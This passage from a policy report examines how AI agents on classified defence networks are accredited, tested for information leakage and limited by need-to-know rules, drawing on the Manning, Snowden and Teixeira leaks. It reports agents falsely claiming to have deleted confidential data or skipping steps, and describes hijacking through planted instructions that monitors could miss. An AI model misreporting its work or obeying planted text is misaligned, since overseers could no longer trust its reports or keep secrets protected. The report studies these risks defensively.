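5. The Defense Security Accreditation Working Group (DSAWG) reviews the case and advises the Information Security Risk Management Committee (ISRMC). The ISRMC decides whether the department can accept the risk, or delegates the decision to the DSAWG. DISA then issues the authorisation.
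6. The organisation patches the product, undergoes compliance visits and renews the accreditation every year.

The product also needs an ATO, either on its own or as part of a larger system. Links to top secret compartmented networks and special access programmes may follow a different approval process, and a single link may involve several authorising officials.

Suppose a guard is approved to pass ship positions in a fixed format, and an office asks the guard's administrator to allow a free-text field for an agent's comments. The agent's own ATO would not cover this change. If the administrator made it anyway, the guard would no longer match its approved configuration. The policy requires someone to notify the chain of command immediately, so that it can decide whether to disconnect the link.

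Yearly renewal is frequent for a government process, but an agent that uses the link might run on several models within the year. The guard's filters would not have changed, so the link could pass renewal even though the text reaching those filters had become quite different.

### What the authorisation covers

Authorisation for an ordinary database covers particular software on particular machines. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model version, prompt, tools, data sources, permissions and saved memory, and on the program that runs its loop. Authorising only the model would leave out most of what determines where information can go.

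Tests by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes also suggest that a model's results can change with the set-up. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* reports that Korea recorded similar patterns to Singapore but lower scores. Both institutes attributed the gap to differences in the environment and the scaffolding (the software around the model). A supplier's test results are therefore useful evidence, but the assessor still needs to test the agent as the office will run it.

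Authorising every agent separately would be impractical. Users had built 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026, and assessing them at one day each would take more than 400 person-years. It would be more practical to authorise a platform with fixed limits on labels, tools, data and recipients. Users could then build agents within those limits without a new authorisation. An agent that needed to exceed them would need its own assessment.

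The official would need an exact record of what the approval covers. One way to provide this is to assign version numbers to the model, prompt, tool list and access policy, and log those numbers for every run. If an agent starts using an unapproved combination, the platform can stop it automatically.

The following rules would fit that arrangement. They are a proposal, and current defence policy does not contain them.

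| Change | Main effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the prompt | Behaviour changes within the same access | Repeat a standard set of tests |
| More documents with labels already approved | The agent can combine more facts | Data owner reviews the risk of compilation |
| Documents from a new compartment | The agent's highest possible label rises | Reopen the decision |
| New model version | Behaviour may change on any task | Repeat all behavioural tests; reopen if leakage rises or an important result changes |
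| New tool that sends or writes outside the approved limits | Information can reach new readers | Reopen the decision |

### A model update and a new mail tool

A model update leaves the port agent's data, tools and permissions unchanged, so the most the agent could disclose stays the same. The search filter and token checks run outside the model and need new tests only if the update alters their code. Everything that relies on the model's judgement needs new tests: whether it leaves out irrelevant personal details, cites the right source for each paragraph, and treats instructions in a document as data.

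An official cannot assume that a more capable model will leak less. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes research in which leading models broke rules about appropriate sharing in up to 51% of cases, and more capable models leaked more. A plausible explanation is that a model that finds more relevant material has more opportunities to include something it shouldn't.

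War on the Rocks argues that constant change in generative models makes "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. On a classified network, the department can at least prevent unannounced changes by hosting a fixed version. This gives assessors time to compare the old and new models on the same tasks. However, the office cannot postpone updates forever if the old version has a known weakness or the supplier stops supporting it.

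Now suppose the model stays the same but the office adds a mail tool. Previously, the agent read four sources and wrote to one drafts folder, which made four flows for the assessor to check. If the tool can send mail to 50 people, there are 200 more:

4 sources × 50 recipients = 200 flows.

Giving an agent that reads from four sources the ability to send mail should reopen its authorisation decision. The mail system and all four sources may already have an authorisation to operate (ATO), but those approvals did not cover a program that reads from the sources and chooses recipients. The agent's old test results, even if perfect, do not cover this change either, because the agent had no way to send anything in those tests. Adding a calculator with no storage or network access would not give the data any new readers, so repeating the standard tests should be enough.

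In cross-domain testing, Adam distinguishes a full assessment of a product from a delta assessment, which covers everything changed since the last test, and a regression assessment, which checks fixes. An agent's owner could similarly use a delta assessment for a new tool, testing every route that includes it. A new model needs something closer to the full assessment, because nobody can identify which behaviours the update left unchanged.

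### Control overlays and test guidance for agents

A standard set of controls for agents would make these decisions easier for authorising officials. In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays for several kinds of AI system, including one for single agents and another for several agents working together. Separate overlays make sense because a chain of agents can lose track of the original user or pass along information that the next agent should not have.

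NIST's general catalogue already covers least privilege, information flow and configuration changes. An overlay could specify how to apply them to agents, for example by stating that a prompt counts as part of the configuration and that a sub-agent's rights may not exceed its parent's. Overlays already exist for other systems, such as the February 2023 cross-domain overlay to CNSSI 1253.

NIST's proposal did not itself create controls that an official could require. CSIAC's changelog, which includes new NIST publications, lists neither agent overlay in its entries up to 3 August 2026. It lists a February 2026 defence manual on cyber testing during development, but nothing specifically about testing agents. Without a finished overlay, an official has to adapt the general controls, and two officials may adapt them differently. That would make reciprocity harder, because the second official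 could not assume the first had tested the same things.

Testing capacity is also a problem. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, lists testing and evaluation requirements among eight bottlenecks that slow AI adoption. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon struggles to establish whether AI works in real use. Both complaints can be true, because a test can take a long time and still measure the wrong thing. Orders to field models faster leave even less time to establish whether they work.

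### An agent that succeeds and still leaks

RealClearWire syndicated the commentary *The Pentagon’s A.I. agents could complete mission and still leak secrets* (Oktenli, 2026) on 1 November 2026. The title's claim would hold, for example, if an agent had drafted Ana's port congestion notice and included the date from the secret report. A test that checked only whether shipping companies received a correct notice would give the agent full marks despite the leak.

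Published tests support the claim for ordinary office work. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, 2026) describes a joint exercise by an international network of AI testing bodies that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* reports that agents in the network's earlier testing had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Korea and Singapore then ran a separate exercise on this problem. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier research concentrated on deliberate theft through prompt injection and similar attacks, although harmless requests can also expose information.

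BABL AI's account of the Korean and Singaporean testing attributes many leaks to agents misunderstanding the context or inventing details. Some agents skipped steps, assumed that an action had worked, or departed from instructions while trying to be helpful. These failures can happen without an attacker, so passing a prompt-injection test is little evidence that an agent will avoid them. However, the tests used civilian tasks such as customer service, and their leakage rates may not apply to an agent behind a good permission filter.

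An assessment has to record leakage separately from success. In an invented example, an office tests its current model and an update on the same 1,000 tasks.

| Result | Current model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no leak | 850 | 850 |
| Completed, with a leak | 50 | 90 |
| Not completed, no leak | 90 | 50 |
| Not completed, with a leak | 10 | 10 |

The update raises the success rate from 90% to 94%, but it also raises the leakage rate from 6% to 10%, and the number of tasks completed safely does not change. Success rate alone is therefore a poor measure. Leakage rate alone would be too, because an agent that refused every task would have a leakage rate of zero.

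The assessor also has to check more than the agent's final answer, because a secret can also leak through a search term, a message to a sub-agent, a saved note or a log. For each of these, the assessor should compare the information with what the recipient is cleared to see and needs to know. The assessor should also count the documents that the agent opened without needing them.

Assessors can easily detect some leaks by planting a unique string of characters in a test document and checking whether it appears in the wrong place. This misses paraphrases, so they could also plant an invented fact, such as a false closure date, and check whether a reader could work it out from the agent's output. A language model can do much of that checking, but BABL AI reports differences between human and model judges, so people should review at least a sample.

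An agent's own report is weak evidence that it completed a task. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that reported deleting confidential information while the underlying data remained accessible. After each test, the assessor should inspect the mailboxes, files and permissions directly. Direct inspection is especially important for spill clean-up, where a false report of success could end the search too early.

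Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. If an agent completes *n* independent test tasks without a leak, the 95% upper limit on its true leakage rate is roughly

3 ÷ *n*.

If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a leak, the 95% upper limit on its leak rate is 1 in 1,000. An office that runs 10,000 similar tasks a week could still have ten leaks a week. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without a leak, and the result would apply only to work that resembles the tests. An official can reasonably use such tests to decide whether a model leaks rarely enough to work within one compartment, but they are not strong enough evidence to justify removing the filter that keeps it out of another.

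## Need to know, need to share and the pull towards broad access

An official who keeps an AI agent inside one compartment gives up whatever it might have found in the others. American agencies argued about this trade-off long before they had AI agents. Since 2001, they have widened access after failures to share information and tightened controls after leaks.

### The 9/11 Commission and the sharing rules

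The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, found that agencies had held information that others needed. For example, the NSA had not distributed information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, a future hijacker, in January 2000. Another agency could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other cases, agencies distributed information only through a compartmented channel, or someone asked for information but the rules prevented sharing it.

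The commissioners objected that need to know assumes an agency can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. They also criticised the incentives, because officials risked prosecution or discipline for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little. They wanted agencies to adopt a "need-to-share" culture instead.

Their remedy was more cautious than that phrase suggests. Each report would separate the information from the sources and methods behind it, so that as many people as possible could read some version. Anyone who needed more could ask for it. The network's rules would determine whether they got it, and the system would log the query. Agencies could search each other's databases, with controls on the data as well as on entry to the network.

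In 2004 Congress passed an intelligence reform act that created the post of director of national intelligence and required action to share information about terrorism, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In 2006 the State Department set up Net-Centric Diplomacy, a database of its diplomatic cables, and connected it to SIPRNet (The Foreign Service Journal, 2011).

Takai and Ferguson (2011) described the result to a Senate committee on behalf of the Pentagon in *Joint Statement for the Record*. SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 defence users at about 2,000 locations. A search returned links from every connected agency that had granted the user access, and a large amount of the data had little or no access control. Agencies had built the searchable network that the commissioners wanted, but not most of the controls planned for it.

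### Manning and the controls on SIPRNet

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had a clearance, a SIPRNet account and a job that involved searching for information. Manning copied State Department cables and other classified material to a compact disc. In 2010 WikiLeaks published thousands of documents on the war in Afghanistan, then 400,000 logs from Iraq, and then began to release the cables. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) described Manning as only suspected of the copying. A court-martial convicted Manning in 2013.

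Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told senators that "we took a risk" so that forces could reach into any database, according to Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011). The Defense Department first moved to stop people from carrying data away, and by March 2011 it had disabled writing to removable media on about 88% of SIPRNet machines. The rest had strict controls, such as requiring two people to be present. The department also planned to issue 500,000 smart cards by the end of 2012 so that systems could link each request to a person.

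The State Department went further and cut SIPRNet users off from its cable database, which stayed available on JWICS. It continued to send cables directly to more than 65 agencies according to their stated needs. *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (Kennedy, 2011) also described a possible compromise in which cleared staff could search the subject lines of cables without seeing the text, then request the ones they needed through their own agency.

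Most of these measures made copying harder or made it easier to trace, but they did not settle how much an analyst should be able to read. Takai and Ferguson expected this to remain difficult. They said software could keep a financial analyst away from most intelligence, but a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". An agent that does general analysis would probably need similar access, because its job is much the same.

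Some people worried that the correction would go too far. Serbu, of Federal News Network, reported that Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, who had sponsored the 2004 sharing legislation, feared that agencies would return to hoarding information. A Markle Foundation task force, whose earlier plan for an information network the 9/11 Commission had praised, told the same hearing that WikiLeaks was not a reason to share less information about terrorism.

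### Snowden and the administrators

Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems at an NSA site in Hawaii, had more technical access than Manning. According to a House Intelligence Committee review, he began using ordinary download tools in the summer of 2012 to copy internal web pages in bulk. He then used his administrator rights to search other employees' network drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their credentials. The copying did not trigger any alerts because his job already involved moving large numbers of files between servers. In 2013 he moved to an analyst's job that gave him access to more documents.

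The committee put the total at more than 1.5 million documents. Snowden and other critics strongly dispute the review's conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). The committee did not interview Snowden, so its account of his motives deserves more doubt than its description of the network's weaknesses.

The committee concluded that some fairly simple changes would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. They included disabling removable media for staff who did not need it and requiring two people for each transfer. The Pentagon had introduced similar controls on SIPRNet after Manning, but they had not protected the NSA's networks in Hawaii.

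The NSA responded with a programme of 40 security measures. In 2016, three years after the leak, the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven that concerned privileged access, meaning access beyond what ordinary use requires. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two partly. For example, it had sorted its administrators into levels with different rights. But its monitoring of privileged users was incomplete, and it had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or the number of people authorised to move data on removable media.

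### Teixeira and the meaning of access

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Air National Guard, which gave him access to JWICS. He posted classified material on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, and the leak became public in 2023.

The Air Force inspector general found that staff had confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it, according to Defense One (2023). Many had "disregarded" the requirement to have a valid reason for looking. MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* adds that definitions of need to know were inconsistent. People in Teixeira's unit knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to act properly, but the inquiry found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel, and tightened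 its need-to-know rules.

Smart cards could not have solved this problem, because they establish who someone is, not whether that person has a reason to open a file. That judgement still depended largely on the user and on colleagues who might notice something odd. Neither safeguard works well for an agent, which has no career to lose and may normally read hundreds of files an hour. A monitor that looks for bulk access could miss a hijacked agent for the same reason that the NSA's monitoring missed Snowden.

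### Why agents renew the pressure

Suppose Ana asks an agent who is behind a tanker's visit to port X. The shipping register names a company, a customs record links the company to a supplier, and a contract file shows what the supplier sells. Neither Ana nor the agent's builder could have listed those documents at the start. The 9/11 Commission criticized need to know because it assumes someone can tell in advance who will need which information, and an agent faces this problem several times in one task.

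Refusals are also more disruptive when nobody is present. An analyst who cannot open a file can telephone its owner or try something else, but an agent running overnight may have to wait until morning. If a job needs access to 20 sources and each request has a 95% chance of approval, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Almost two-thirds of such jobs would meet at least one refusal. The easiest remedy is to give the agent a broader account. The benefit is visible the next morning, but any harm from the extra access goes unseen unless something goes wrong.

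Joint operations increase the pressure for broad access because the armed services and intelligence agencies own different data. A fuel shortage recorded in an Army database might matter only because a Navy schedule shows a ship arriving early. An agent with access to only one of these sources would miss the connection.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

Secretary Pete Hegseth backed wider access in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 that committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Two of the memorandum's seven lead projects concern agents. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to striking a target, and Enterprise Agents covers administrative work.

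The memorandum gives every part of the department 30 days to send the CDAO, the department's digital and AI office, a catalogue of its data at all classification levels and the ways to access it. Intelligence data must receive parallel treatment. The CDAO may direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the matter or pass it to the deputy secretary.

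These rules largely reverse the incentive that the 9/11 Commission criticised, because an office must now explain why it withheld data. They do not abolish need to know, since requiring a valid purpose is a similar test, but a purpose as broad as "support operations in the Pacific" could justify almost anything. The memorandum also does not specify whether an agent can count as a cleared user or whether only the person it works for can.

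Hegseth used the phrase "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not say whether "alignment" meant the behaviour of AI systems or agreement among offices. New models are supposed to reach users within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to repeat an agent's security tests. The CDAO must also use its authority to speed up cross-domain data access and the reuse of authorisations.

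A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from a statute. It presumably cannot waive need to know itself, which comes from a presidential order, but it might be able to waive departmental rules that implement it. A companion memorandum would restructure Advana, the department's data platform, around a new War Data Platform with standardised, secure access, according to *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation, Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

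The strategy's measures of success also favour broad access. The CDAO must track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission, and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. The public memorandum does not require a similar count of leaks or of documents that agents opened without needing them. A manager who narrows an agent's access could therefore lose credit when tasks go unfinished but get no credit for protecting documents.

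Michael Aaron Cody criticises this approach in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026). He argues that rapid adoption means more credentials, stored projects and data movement, and that convenience gradually weakens users' discipline. He also expects allies to ask whether their information is still safe in American systems. Cody offers no measurements and acknowledges that the rollout has not yet led to a catastrophic breach. But his argument fits the Teixeira case, in which people had become used to treating access as permission.

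### Cossa and Bradley on access

Douglas Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, told an intelligence conference in August 2026 that agents had turned zero trust "on its head", Breaking Defense reported. But he also argued that detailed access rules could speed up work. Rules that get data to exactly the functions that need it become a "key mission enabler", he said, though people tend to regard security as friction.

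This is plausible where a rule that approves a valid request in a second replaces a week of e-mails between data owners. Owners may also share more if they can share one record without opening the whole database. However, Cossa gave no figures. In published tests, information-flow control often reduced the number of tasks that agents completed, so precise rules do not guarantee faster work.

Admiral Frank Bradley of Special Operations Command expected adversaries to concentrate increasingly on "human frailty", such as exhaustion or a lapse in discipline, and said that networks should be designed for it. He emphasised containing the damage from one person's mistake through layered defences, compartments and need-to-know limits on the data itself. His reasoning about people also applies to an agent that follows a planted instruction. Bradley and Cossa both want limits on the data itself, so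 they disagree less than the contrast between sharing and secrecy suggests.

### One broad agent or fifty narrow ones

Suppose an agency has 50 collections of 20,000 documents each, one million in all. The collections form 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. For simplicity, assume that each pair and each group of three contains the answer to one useful question. The table uses invented numbers to compare four arrangements.

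| Arrangement | Documents one hijacked agent can read | Two-collection questions answered | Three-collection questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all 50 collections | 1,000,000 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| Fifty agents with one collection each | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifty agents with five collections each | 100,000 | At most 500 | At most 500 |
| One agent with access granted for each task | 1,000 per task | About 990 | About 14,300 |

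In the first two rows, strict compartments reduce the exposure from one hijacked agent by 98%, but no agent can answer a question that requires more than one collection. The agents could send each other their findings, but every message would need a label and a check.

Giving each agent five collections is a weak compromise. Exposure rises fivefold, yet the agents can answer at most 41% of the two-collection questions and under 3% of the three-collection ones. This arrangement makes sense only if the agency already knows which collections belong together.

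The last row represents data-level control, assuming that the agent may open up to 1,000 documents per task and that the rules correctly approve 90% of the collections it needs. The agent then succeeds on 81% of questions that need two collections and 73% of those that need three. The exposure figure holds only if the agency discovers the hijacking within one task. An attacker who controlled the agent for 100 tasks could collect up to 100,000 documents, and a fault in the program that grants access could expose all one million.

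How often hijackings happen matters too. If every agent has a 2% chance of being hijacked in a year, the expected exposure from the broad agent is

0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 documents,

and the expected exposure from the fifty single-collection agents is

50 × 0.02 × 20,000 = 20,000 documents.

On these assumptions, compartments replace a small chance of losing everything with a 64% chance of losing at least one collection, without reducing the average loss. An intelligence agency should usually prefer the second risk, because a million documents together reveal connections that one collection does not.

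The equal 2% chance probably understates the broad agent's risk. If it does the work of all fifty, it will read the same planted documents, and its chance of being hijacked could also approach 64%. Its expected exposure would then be about 640,000 documents. On the other hand, fifty agents that run on the same model may all fail on the same malicious text. An attacker who planted that text in a notice that every agent reads could gain access to all fifty collections despite the compartments.

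These numbers count what a hijacked agent can read, not what an adversary receives. An agency that wants an agent to read widely for a particular job can therefore reduce the risk by removing the agent's ability to send information.

The 9/11 Commission's example also weakens the case for giving agents permanent broad access. The NSA's information on al Hazmi went unused because nobody asked for it, whereas an agent can ask every connected agency in seconds. The agent mainly needs to learn that a relevant document exists and get a quick decision on access. Kennedy's subject-line search is a possible model. The agent would search a catalogue, request specific documents and, after a check on both the agent and its user, receive access for that task only.

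The catalogues that Hegseth ordered could be a starting point, although they describe collections rather than individual documents. The seven-day deadline for justifying refusals would be too slow for agents, which would need automatic rules that grant or refuse access immediately. The agent would continue with what it had and list any refusals for Ana to review in the morning. Catalogue entries would need labels, as file names do, and the most sensitive compartments should stay out of the shared catalogue.
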